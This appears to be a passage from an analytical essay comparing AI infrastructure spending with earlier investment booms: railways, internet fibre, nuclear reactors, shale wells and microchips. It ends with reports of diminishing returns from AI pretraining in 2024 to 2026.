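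Railway companies abandoned many of their planned lines, and by 1852 they had built only about 60% of the mileage Parliament had approved. To judge how much past spending distorted their choices, we would need to know how far along each abandoned line was, and whether companies finished other lines that would not repay even the remaining cost of construction.

### A sum that investors could have done in 1846

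The stronger criticism of the investors concerns their decision to start. By August 1846, they could see from public figures that railways would need at least £200 million of capital by about 1850. A 10% return on that would require £20 million of profit a year. Even if running costs took only a third of revenue, the railways would have to bring in £30 million a year. Their revenue was £6 million in 1845 and £15 million in 1852, after most of the building.

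Lardner, whose fourfold rule had encouraged many investors, published most of the figures for this calculation in October 1846. Few people used them, and dividends collapsed about three years later. Investors tended to study their own line's prospects, and the forecast for one line could be sensible even when the forecasts for every line could not all come true. The promoters of a line to Harrogate expected it to take in £20,000 a year as the town's only railway. Rival companies built two more, and the line took in £10,557. Odlyzko thinks such competition was probably the main reason revenue forecasts failed in the 1840s after succeeding in the 1830s.

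One chairman, George Carr Glyn of the newly merged London and North-Western Railway, warned his shareholders in August 1846 that in his personal opinion the existing dividend couldn't last. The shares fell by about 5% in two days, and a railway newspaper saw "no reasonable cause" for the fall. Other chairmen could hardly have missed that the shares fell after he spoke frankly.

### Experienced investors made the same mistake

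Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined extensive records of who invested in 1845 and 1846 and found very few of the clergymen and widows who, in the popular story, bought worthless railways from swindlers. Railway insiders invested substantial amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. They should have done better if they had known that the lines would disappoint. Some promoters were certainly crooks, but most seem to have believed the forecasts they were selling.

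Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that share prices correctly reflected upcoming changes in dividends over the short term but not further ahead. Campbell concludes that investors were short-sighted but rational, because they acted sensibly on the expectations they had. Odlyzko calls the same episode a "collective hallucination", because the information needed to form better expectations was in print. They disagree mostly about what counts as rational. In both accounts, investors paid close attention to the next dividend or call for capital, and very little to what the finished network would earn.

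Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, found little evidence in daily share prices for the theory that prices rose and fell without investors making a mistake. According to this theory, a new technology becomes a risk to the whole economy once everyone adopts it, so investors might rationally pay less for its shares as it spreads.

### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

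Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation funded the internet's main long-distance network and measured its traffic, which roughly doubled each year. Private carriers then took over, and most didn't publish their traffic figures. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimate that traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996. That is tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, so a claim in 1996 that traffic was doubling every 100 days would have been only slightly exaggerated.

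In 1997 the growth of internet traffic fell back to about a doubling each year, but a government report soon repeated the claim of much faster growth. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published *The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues. Its introduction states as fact that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". A later chapter attributes the estimate to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom. The endnote cites a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, which sold software to help networks cope with heavy traffic, rather than UUNET or any measurements. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the white paper and found no data in it from after 1996. After the Commerce Department report came out, the Associated Press reported the doubling as something "the government said".

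The two growth rates lead to very different plans for a network that takes years to build.

| | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic doubles every 100 days | 12.6-fold | about 25,000-fold |
| Traffic doubles every year | 2-fold | 16-fold |

Coffman and Odlyzko worked at the research laboratories of AT&T, another telephone company, but relied on public information. They estimated total traffic in several ways. One started from the roughly 20 million American households with internet accounts, which used them for around 25 hours a month at 5,000 bits a second, or roughly 1,000 terabytes a month in all. Offices had more computers than homes did, so total traffic was probably at least twice that. Statistics from the points where networks exchange traffic, and statements by the carrier MCI, suggested 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. Coffman and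 Odlyzko warned that their margin of error was large, but the estimates were good enough to tell twofold growth from twelvefold.

Anyone could have spotted the problem by comparing UUNET's claims. John Sidgmore, WorldCom's chief operating officer, said in one interview that the company's internet revenue was doubling every year and that the capacity of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. For both to be true, prices would normally have to fall by about 80% a year, and UUNET's prices hadn't fallen nearly that much.

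Two years later, Odlyzko's *Internet growth* gave an even simpler check. If traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, then by the end of 2000 half a billion users would each have been moving 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits a second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

### Who knew, and who gained

Each carrier had exact figures for its own network, and the larger ones could estimate a good deal about their rivals from the traffic they exchanged. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed in the late 1990s about claims of rapid traffic growth, and posted the results to their mailing list as *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Engineers who had joined small companies in that period had mostly taken the claims seriously. One remembered a business whose traffic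 had grown a thousandfold in two years, and it was natural to suppose that others had grown as fast. Veterans at the large carriers had known by then that the claims were false, but hadn't said so in public.

Managers at the carrier Genuity kept quiet about its slower growth because they thought people would conclude it was losing customers to UUNET. Some engineers felt it would be disloyal to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Many also found the claim of twelvefold growth useful because it reduced scrutiny of expansion plans. Odlyzko thinks few people lied.

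At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division, WorldNet, was still telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. Its managers hadn't heard of the research that Coffman and Odlyzko had published two years earlier at the same company. When customers asked about the discrepancy, the managers called in Odlyzko, who persuaded them that traffic was only doubling each year. This was good news for AT&T, because its own traffic was growing fourfold and its market share was therefore rising fast. But many people at the meeting seemed disappointed. Some of them had believed in the faster growth, and the story that AT&T was falling behind had also been a good way to get money from headquarters.

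The veterans had the right forecast but kept it to themselves because sharing it would have harmed their employer or their budget. That is closer to protecting a reputation than to the sunk-cost error, which isn't needed to explain what any of these people did.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months was most useful to companies raising money. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, presented it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre couldn't keep up with demand. A correction published two years earlier had put growth close to 100% a year, as did a joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey. Some consultants had also reached similar estimates independently. The internet research group CAIDA estimated that the true growth figures took five years to emerge, because providers wouldn't release their data.

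According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet*, telecom shares crashed in 2000 when investors realised that carriers had built or were building far more capacity than the traffic required. It isn't clear that the published correction contributed much to the crash. Investors could have learned of the excess capacity from falling prices for it, which mattered more to them than a dispute over traffic volumes.

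### Empty fibre and its later use

Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* reports that companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same four years, better equipment for sending many colours of light down one fibre raised the capacity of each strand about 100-fold. Total potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. Odlyzko's estimates in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* imply that traffic grew about 17-fold.

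Capacity had grown about 30 times as much as traffic. If the 100-day claim had been true, traffic would have grown 25,000-fold and the new network would have been 50 times too small, so a carrier that believed the claim had good reason to keep laying cable. At the actual rate of growth, better equipment alone would have let the fibre in place in 1997 carry all the country's extra traffic on average, with room to spare, though individual routes may still have needed new cable.

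Companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre networks. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with more than $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July after admitting that it had misstated its accounts, so false traffic figures were only part of its trouble. Internet traffic kept doubling each year through the crash, but overcapacity held revenue down.

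At that rate, traffic would absorb a 30-fold surplus in about five years if nobody added capacity, or in a little over eight if growth slowed to 50% a year. Online video and cloud computing eventually brought much of the idle fibre into use. Owners could also upgrade old strands by changing the equipment at each end, without digging up the cable. Most of the benefit went to internet users and those who had bought the networks cheaply.

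Railway investors had to wait even longer for the returns they expected. In 1845 they implicitly expected the industry to earn as much as £60 million a year by about 1850. It earned £109 million in 1905. They were right about the technology, but at an interest rate of 3.5%, a pound received 50 years late is worth only 18 pence.

### How far AI spending resembles the two booms

Scaling laws are more like the railway passenger counts than the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The passenger counts were accurate, but investors wrongly assumed that revenue would follow. The fall in loss with extra compute is also well measured, whereas nobody had evidence after 1996 that internet traffic was still doubling that fast. As with the railways, most of the uncertainty is about whether the measured trend will lead to profit.

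Access to data is a closer parallel with fibre. The most recent figures on falling loss come from the companies that are raising money, and OpenAI's leave out the compute. But outsiders can still compare growth in use with growth in revenue, the kind of check that exposed UUNET's claims. Use of Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, has grown much faster than large companies' spending on it. Falling AI prices could explain that gap, whereas the gap at UUNET was suspicious because prices were steady.

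The AI companies' best reply to both comparisons is that customers are already using what they have built. That sets AI apart from the fibre networks of 2001, but much less from the earlier years of each boom. Railways were busy in 1845, and their dividends were rising. In 1997 carriers couldn't get enough equipment to meet demand, and the engineers who wrote to Odlyzko thought this was one reason traffic growth slowed that year. Shortages justified some of the building in both cases. The builders misjudged how much more capacity customers would pay for several years later, and full data centres in 2026 don't show how much more customers will pay for in 2030.

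AI developers could also repeat the Harrogate mistake. Each may have a believable forecast that depends on winning customers its rivals are also counting on. Investors could check for this by adding up every company's planned capacity and estimating the total revenue it would need, which railway investors neglected to do. This is easier for AI than it was for railways in 1846, because a few companies do most of the building and publish their spending plans every quarter.

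The AI boom is so far smaller relative to GDP, at least for its five largest builders, whose forecast spending for 2026 is 2.4% of American GDP. British railway investment in 1847 was about 7% of GDP. Most of the AI money comes from highly profitable companies, rather than from individuals paying calls (instalments on their shares) out of their savings. If demand disappoints, Alphabet can absorb losses that would have ruined a railway shareholder, but developers and data-centre companies that depend on outside finance are less able to do so.

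The largest difference is how long the assets last. The table shows how much $100 of each asset must earn every year, after running costs, to give its owner a 10% return. The lifetimes for track and fibre are round numbers for illustration.

| Asset | Useful life, years | Earnings needed each year, $ | Years of use left if customers arrive five years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway track | 50 | 10.1 | 45 |
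| Optical fibre | 25 | 11.0 | 20 |
| AI chips, longer estimate | 6 | 23.0 | 1 |
| AI chips, shorter estimate | 3 | 40.2 | 0 |

Chips have to earn at least twice as much each year as fibre, and they have to start almost immediately. If AI companies build five years too early, anyone who buys their chips out of bankruptcy will get very little, whereas the buyers of unused fibre could use it for decades. Buildings and power connections will last longer, but most of the spending goes on chips and other equipment.

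Fibre wears out slowly, so the surplus of 2001 kept prices low for years. A surplus of AI capacity should clear sooner because chips have shorter lives. If they last six years and companies stop buying them, about a sixth of the stock retires each year. This assumes that companies do stop buying and that newer chips don't add capacity faster than old ones retire. In the fibre boom, most of the surplus came from better equipment rather than extra cable.

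## Reactors, shale wells and microchips: three curves that attracted capital

Railway and fibre investors relied mainly on traffic figures. Three other industries raised money with curves that look more like scaling laws. American utilities ordered nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s because they expected each kilowatt of capacity to get cheaper. Shale companies showed investors a standard forecast of how much oil a well would produce over its life. Chipmakers planned on the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Reactors became more expensive and many wells fell short of their forecasts, but transistor counts kept doubling for about half a century. The spending changed the results in all three industries, but it clearly improved them only in chips.

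### Why utilities expected cheaper reactors

Utilities had reason to expect savings both from building larger plants and from building more of them. By a common engineering rule of thumb, the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so doubling the capacity raises the total cost by 52% and cuts the cost per kilowatt by 24%. Utilities had already saved money this way on larger coal plants. Practice could also lower costs. In many factories, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this a learning curve, and it is a power law, like the formula for loss.

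Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, describe how these hopes shaped prices. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt. Coal plants cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt, and nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal. By one account, General Electric's engineers expected the company to lose money on Oyster Creek but break even if it could build two more plants like it.

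If costs fall by 20% each time the number of plants built doubles, the first three plants cost an average of 83% as much as the first. But General Electric charged $91 million for Oyster Creek, and a later government study estimated the real cost at around $170 million. With costs falling at that rate, General Electric would have needed to build nearly 20 identical plants at that price to break even. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost roughly $1 billion on 13 fixed-price plants, and General Electric stopped offering such contracts in the United States in 1966.

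Utilities kept ordering reactors without fixed prices, and they seem to have treated the earlier fixed prices as evidence of what reactors cost. The table gives the average cost estimate made soon after each year's orders and the April 1976 estimate for the same reactors. The 1966 costs exclude fixed-price plants.

| Year of order | Reactors ordered | Early estimate, $ per kilowatt | Estimate in 1976, $ per kilowatt |
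|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 21 | 122 | 429 |
| 1967 | 31 | 148 | 539 |
| 1968 | 16 | 156 | 578 |
| 1969 | 8 | 208 | 701 |
| 1970 | 15 | 217 | 501 |
| 1971 | 21 | 301 | 591 |
| 1972 | 38 | 420 | 722 |
| 1973 | 37 | 583 | 678 |

Inflation explains only part of the increase. General prices rose by 67% between 1968 and 1976, but the estimate for the 1967 reactors more than doubled even after adjusting for inflation.

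U.S. utilities ordered 83 reactors between 1965 and 1969, yet at the end of 1969 the country had only 12 in operation, most of them small. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) notes that actual cost figures for the earliest commercial plants became available only after utilities had ordered most of the plants that now exist.

Some warnings came early. General Electric told shareholders in 1967 that its earlier commitments were still hurting its earnings, and the president of the National Coal Association pointed out what this implied about reactor prices. He represented a competing industry, but he was right. In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission ordered a cost estimate for a large plant, which came out at about $135 per kilowatt. Its next estimate, published in June 1969, was $250.

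The industry blamed the trouble on a temporary rush of orders that factories, building crews and regulators couldn't keep up with. A Westinghouse executive said in 1970 that once the rush was over, plants would reliably take five years to build. Montgomery and Quirk agree that bottlenecks caused most of the early cost increases. They blame the later ones mainly on environmental reviews, stricter safety standards and other changes that opponents of the plants won in the licensing process. The bottleneck explanation was therefore largely correct, but it led utilities to expect, wrongly, that costs would settle down.

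Montgomery and Quirk also defend the utilities, pointing out that coal plants were getting more expensive too and that a utility that used several fuels was less exposed to a rise in the price of any one of them. Utilities also had a financial incentive to build reactors. Regulators set a utility's allowed profit as a percentage of its investment, so an expensive plant could earn its owner more than a cheap one. After 1974, demand weakened and finance became harder to get. Utilities cancelled more reactors than they ordered in both 1975 and 1976.

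### What happened as reactors got larger

The expected savings from size didn't appear in the United States. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, review the American studies and find that nearly all of them associate larger reactors with higher costs per megawatt. One explanation, named partly after Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, is that as companies gained experience, they designed bigger reactors, which were more complicated and took longer to build. On this account, the extra complexity added more to costs than the experience saved.

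Some of the last American reactors of that era took 13 to 17 years to finish and cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*. The estimates in the table had already risen sharply by 1976, three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which raised costs and which many people blame for the increase. Koomey and Hultman's *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007) examined 99 American reactors and argued that forecasters should have to justify cost estimates far from the historical median.

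France was a fairer test of learning because a single state-owned utility built 58 reactors to a few standard designs. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimates that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after inflation. Average construction time doubled from 63 months to 126. When costs began to rise, French planners moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300-megawatt ones, hoping that economies of scale would offset the increase, but the added complexity cost more than the larger size saved.

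Grubler had to estimate construction costs from annual spending totals. France's national auditor later published the official costs, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them to calculate an increase of 3.8% a year, compared with 9% on Grubler's estimates. They also found that costs fell when the utility repeated the same type of reactor, but that experience with other types didn't have that effect.

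Researchers still dispute whether rising costs are inherent in nuclear power. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes a study of 349 reactors in seven countries. The study found that the American experience was unusual and that costs in South Korea fell continuously. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and have not been independently audited.

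They also object to the study's use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. At an interest rate of 8%, a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion costs about $1.2 billion if construction takes five years and $1.5 billion if it takes ten. Overnight costs therefore omit much of the expense of delays. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, reply that their critics confuse trends in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs.

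South Korea's experience suggests that reactor costs don't have to rise. But the American utilities were counting on saving money by rapidly building ever larger plants, and neither side has found evidence that this worked in the United States after the 1960s.

### The Washington Public Power Supply System

A group of public utilities in Washington State made the same bet with borrowed money. They set out to build five large nuclear plants at once through an agency called the Washington Public Power Supply System. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) reports that utilities in the region expected electricity use to grow by 7% a year in the 1970s, as it had in the past. It grew by 4% a year instead. Over ten years, 7% growth nearly doubles demand, while 4% growth raises it by 48%.

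The forecasts looked better supported than they were. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, explains that many small utilities had no forecasters and relied on forecasts from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold them power. They passed these forecasts to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville.

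Bonneville took on most of the financial risk of the first three plants. A change in tax rules prevented it from doing the same for plants 4 and 5, so 88 utilities signed take-or-pay contracts for them in July 1976. They agreed to pay their shares "whether or not any of the Projects are completed, operable or operating". A month earlier, Bonneville had formally warned its customers that it might be unable to meet their growing needs by the mid-1980s. Utilities that doubted the forecasts could still fear being left without power if everyone else signed.

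Seattle declined to join. To settle a lawsuit by an environmental group, the city had paid for an independent forecast. Unlike the regional forecasters, the independent forecasters accounted for people using less electricity as it became more expensive. They concluded that Seattle could meet much of its growth in demand by saving energy. Bonneville also had a consultant's report showing that saving energy could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear power. It withheld the report until October, after the 88 utilities had signed, although reporters had already learned its contents.

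The Supply System raised its cost estimate for plants 4 and 5 by $540 million, or 23%, one month after the signing. The Council gives the original and later estimates for all five plants.

| Plant | Original estimate, $bn | Later cost or estimate, $bn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.3 | Work stopped in 1982 at 65% complete |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | Opened in 1984 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | Work stopped in 1983 at 76% complete |
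| 4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | Abandoned in 1982 at 24% complete |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.2 | Abandoned in 1982 at 16% complete |

Higher costs also weakened the demand that was supposed to pay for the plants. Bonneville quadrupled its wholesale price between 1979 and 1983 to cover the cost of the first three plants, and the region's average retail price rose from 1.7 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Customers used less electricity than the utilities had forecast, partly because building plants to meet the forecast had raised prices.

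For plants 4 and 5, the Supply System put off this effect by borrowing the money to pay interest on its earlier bonds. By March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed went to interest. The utilities liked the arrangement because they didn't have to raise their customers' bills during construction, but it also meant nobody had to decide each year whether the plants were still worth paying for. In July 1981 the Supply System's bankers refused to support more borrowing unless the utilities helped pay the interest. The utilities refused, and the Supply System abandoned both plants in January 1982.

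By then it had spent almost as much as the original estimate for two finished plants. Sunk costs, which De Bondt and Makhija examined at other American utilities, may have helped keep work going. But the utilities' take-or-pay promises explain much of why it continued, even without sunk costs, because lenders had little reason to ask about demand while 88 utilities had promised to pay regardless.

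The utilities now owed about $7 billion over 30 years, including interest, for plants that would never produce electricity. Many went to court. In *Chemical Bank v. WPPSS* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court ruled that state law allowed the Washington utilities to buy electricity and own power plants, but that these contracts provided for neither. The contracts gave the utilities no ownership of the plants, and an unconditional promise to pay "for no electricity is hardly the purchase of electricity". The utilities therefore had no legal power to sign them. That decision covered 28 Washington cities and utility districts, and the trial court then released all 88 participants, according to a later Washington Supreme Court ruling.

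The Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in August 1983, the largest municipal default in American history at the time. When the SEC (1988) closed its investigation, it called the court's decision the "precipitating factor" in the default. The bondholders reached a settlement in 1989. Bonneville's customers remained responsible for their share of the first three plants and will be paying off that debt until 2044.

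Lenders had relied on the contracts without knowing whether they were valid. According to the Council, the Supply System and Bonneville wouldn't allow a test case before the contracts were signed, and lawyers had approved only 72 of the 88 when the first long-term bonds went on sale. AI companies are very unlikely to escape their compute commitments on the same grounds, because private companies have broad powers to sign contracts. The closer parallel is Anthropic's right to defer rent on Broadcom's equipment and let the interest build up, which also delays the point at which a wrong forecast becomes expensive.

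### How a type curve turns early output into a lifetime forecast

Shale companies drill sideways through rock and fracture it with water, sand and chemicals. Oil flows quickly at first, then much more slowly. A type curve shows the average output over time that a company expects from wells in one region, and the area under the curve is a typical well's expected lifetime output. Companies showed these curves to investors to explain why a well costing several million dollars would be profitable.

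Engineers often fit the decline with this formula:

q = q₀ / (1 + bDt)^(1/b)

Here q is output at time t, q₀ is initial output, D is the initial rate of decline, and b determines how much the decline slows as the well ages. Operators can estimate q₀ and D fairly soon after a well starts producing, but b mostly affects output in later years. The table assumes a well that starts at 1,000 barrels a day with D equal to 2 per year.

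| b | Output in the first year, barrels | Output over 30 years, barrels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 194,000 | 568,000 |
| 1.0 | 200,000 | 750,000 |
| 1.2 | 206,000 | 953,000 |

First-year output differs from the middle case by only 3%, well within the normal variation between wells, but lifetime output differs by about a quarter. A company could choose the highest curve without contradicting any of its data.

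*Fracking's Secret Problem* (Olson, Elliott and Matthews, 2019), published in the Wall Street Journal, compared the forecasts that 29 large producers gave investors for about 16,000 wells with later estimates from the consulting firm Rystad Energy. About two-thirds of the companies' forecasts from 2014 to 2017 looked too high. In total, the companies were on course to produce nearly 10% less than forecast, a shortfall of almost a billion barrels over 30 years. Rystad's estimates were also forecasts, but they were based on several more years of output.

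Some companies' forecasts were much further off. Pioneer Natural Resources had forecast about 1.3 million barrels from each well in the Eagle Ford area of Texas, while the *Journal* estimated 482,000, according to the environmental news site DeSmog. In the larger Permian Basin, Pioneer forecast 960,000 barrels per well and the *Journal* estimated 720,000.

Even the average error of 10% could be serious. Suppose a well costs $8 million and each barrel brings in $12 after running costs and taxes. If the company forecasts 750,000 barrels, it expects a profit of $1 million. With 10% less oil, it makes only $100,000, which is 90% less than it expected.

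Drilling more wells could also make the type curve worse. Companies usually start in the best rock, so a curve fitted to early wells describes places they have already drilled. Later wells may be in poorer rock, or so close to existing ones that they draw on the same oil. In 2017, MIT researchers Justin Montgomery and Francis O'Sullivan found that forecasters had also credited better technology with gains in well output that came partly from drilling in better places.

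Shale companies couldn't pause drilling to see how old wells turned out without quickly losing output, and their share prices depended on growth. In late 2019, wells less than a year old supplied 45% of American shale and similar oil, and wells from 2018 supplied another 25%, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology.

When the *Wall Street Journal* published its analysis in January 2019, oil had fallen by 40% in three months. The paper reported that drillers were under pressure to spend less because most had yet to make money consistently. After oil prices collapsed again in 2020, shareholders pressed companies to pay out cash instead of drilling as much as they could. In early 2022, with oil above $90 a barrel, Pioneer's chief executive said that the company wouldn't change its growth plans even at $200.

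American oil output later set new records, so the technology worked. Shareholders could impose restraint because most shale companies had needed outside money for years. The largest AI builders have had more freedom, but if Alphabet, Amazon and Meta keep spending more than their operations bring in, their investors will gain some of the same influence.

### Moore's law as a shared timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Nothing in physics requires either rate. Lu describes Moore's law as a coordination device, useful because the whole industry could plan around it.

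A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, wafers and testing equipment at about the same time. Suppose a machine maker has to spend $1 billion to be ready, and will earn $2 billion if the other suppliers are ready too, or nothing if they aren't. If it thinks the chance that they will be ready is 40%, it expects to lose $200 million and shouldn't invest. If a published timetable convinces it that the chance is 80%, it expects to gain $600 million. The other suppliers can make the same calculation, and if they all invest, the industry meets the timetable.

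The American chip industry began publishing such timetables, called roadmaps, in the early 1990s, and an international version followed later in the decade. They listed the dimensions chips should reach each year and marked the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. Suppliers could see which research would find buyers. A 1984 law had reduced the antitrust risk of joint research, so competitors could discuss the tools they would all need without agreeing on output or prices.

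Chipmakers sometimes funded their suppliers' research. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC bought shares in ASML, a Dutch company developing machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and contributed over €1 billion to its research. The machines still entered mass production years later than the industry had hoped. The chipmakers were paying to solve a specific technical problem, whereas AI suppliers' investments in labs mostly help the labs buy more of what the suppliers already sell.

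Chipmakers could afford all this because each step made their product cheaper. If a new process doubles the number of transistors on a silicon wafer and raises the wafer's cost by 20%, each transistor costs 40% less. Lower prices brought chips into personal computers, phones and cars, and the extra sales paid for the next generation of factories.

### Eighteen times the research effort

The doublings also became much harder to achieve. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the research effort behind them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the total research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get an equivalent number of researchers. By 2014 the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to sustain the same rate of doubling. Each researcher's contribution to the growth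 rate had fallen by nearly 7% a year.

A company can keep a performance curve straight by spending more each year, so the curve alone doesn't reveal diminishing returns. An investor in 1990 who saw only the smooth curve of transistor counts would have missed them. Charts of AI progress against time can hide diminishing returns in the same way.

But the 18-fold increase in effort was small compared with the gain. Over the same 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, an increase of more than two million-fold. Returns per researcher fell when measured as percentage growth but rose enormously when measured in transistors. The industry mainly needed customers to pay for the additional transistors, and they did.

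The research effort also grew slowly enough for the industry to keep up. An 18-fold increase over 43 years is about 7% a year. The capital spending of the five largest American AI builders is on course to almost double in 2026, and at that rate it would rise 18-fold in a little over four years. Capital spending and research effort are different things, so this compares only their pace. But AI companies have far less time to find customers who will pay for each increase.

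Even the chip industry's progress eventually slowed. Intel said in 2015 that the interval between its chip generations had stretched to about two and a half years, and the industry's international roadmap published its final edition the year after. The number of companies that could make the most advanced chips fell from more than twenty in the early 2000s to three by the end of the 2010s, partly because few could afford the factories.

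### Which of these conditions AI shares

AI clearly shares the growing demand and, as in chips, lower prices have led to much more use.

AI developers are less assured of falling unit costs than chipmakers were. Moving along Moore's curve made each transistor cheaper, whereas moving along a scaling law doesn't reduce the cost of a computing operation. For that, AI developers rely partly on the chip industry, which has found Moore's curve increasingly expensive to maintain.

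AI has much less coordination. The nearest thing to a shared timetable comes from Nvidia, which now aims to release a new generation of chips every year. Makers of memory, cooling and power equipment plan around that schedule. But the labs don't publish a shared list of unsolved problems, and they treat many of their results as trade secrets. Firms can invest heavily because they fear their rivals, but that fear doesn't help a supplier work out which technical problem to solve next.

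### When money bends a curve

Spending lowers costs most reliably when a company makes the same thing many times. Koomey and colleagues find that costs have fallen much faster for technologies built as many identical units, such as solar panels, than for those scaled up by making one unit larger, such as reactors. The French results fit this, since the utility learned only while it repeated a design. AI involves both kinds of scaling. Chips and server racks are mass-produced, and operators can reuse data-centre designs. A frontier training run is more like a reactor, because it is usually larger than the last and uses new methods, so some of the earlier experience may not apply.

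Training runs give results sooner than reactors did. An American reactor whose owner applied for a construction permit in 1966 took about seven years to begin commercial operation, and utilities ordered dozens more in the meantime. A lab usually learns within months how well a model works. AI companies should therefore notice a failing curve sooner than utilities did, but this helps only if they can still act on what they learn. A lab that discovers a problem in six months but has signed for ten years of capacity has much the same difficulty as the 88 utilities.

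Investment can make a curve worse when demand outruns the supply of something scarce. The rush of reactor orders caused shortages of skilled workers and pressure vessels, and shale companies used up their best drilling sites. AI companies are already paying more for memory chips and for compute at short notice. Some of these shortages will ease as suppliers expand, as happens with most manufactured goods. High-quality text written by people is more like the best drilling sites, because factories can't make more of it, although developers can train on text that models produce.

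Buying more capacity doesn't change some features of a curve. An oil company can't add oil to the rock by drilling more wells. Similarly, a developer that buys ten times as much compute moves further along its scaling law, but doesn't change the exponent or lower the minimum loss set by the unpredictability of text. A better training method can produce a better curve, and developers may find one by spending money on research. The chip industry found new methods for decades, but it could never have calculated from the curve what the next one would cost.

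## How AI firms responded to signs of diminishing returns, 2024 to 2026

AI firms faced their first widespread public doubts about scaling in November 2024. The Information reported on November 9 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some of the company's researchers weren't sure it was better at coding. Four days later Bloomberg reported that Google's new Gemini model had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start a rival lab, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

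Altman replied on the social network X that "there is no wall", and Jensen Huang told Nvidia's investors that pretraining was still scaling. Spending plans kept growing. In January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

### What the loss figures later showed

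At the time, nobody outside the labs could check the reports of a plateau. OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses two years later, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
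| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's loss had therefore hardly changed in the 20 months before the reports. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

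The November 2024 reports of diminishing returns were right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI, but AI was still improving. Reinforcement learning was raising capability scores while loss barely moved. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in its capabilities index to April 2024, seven months before the reports.

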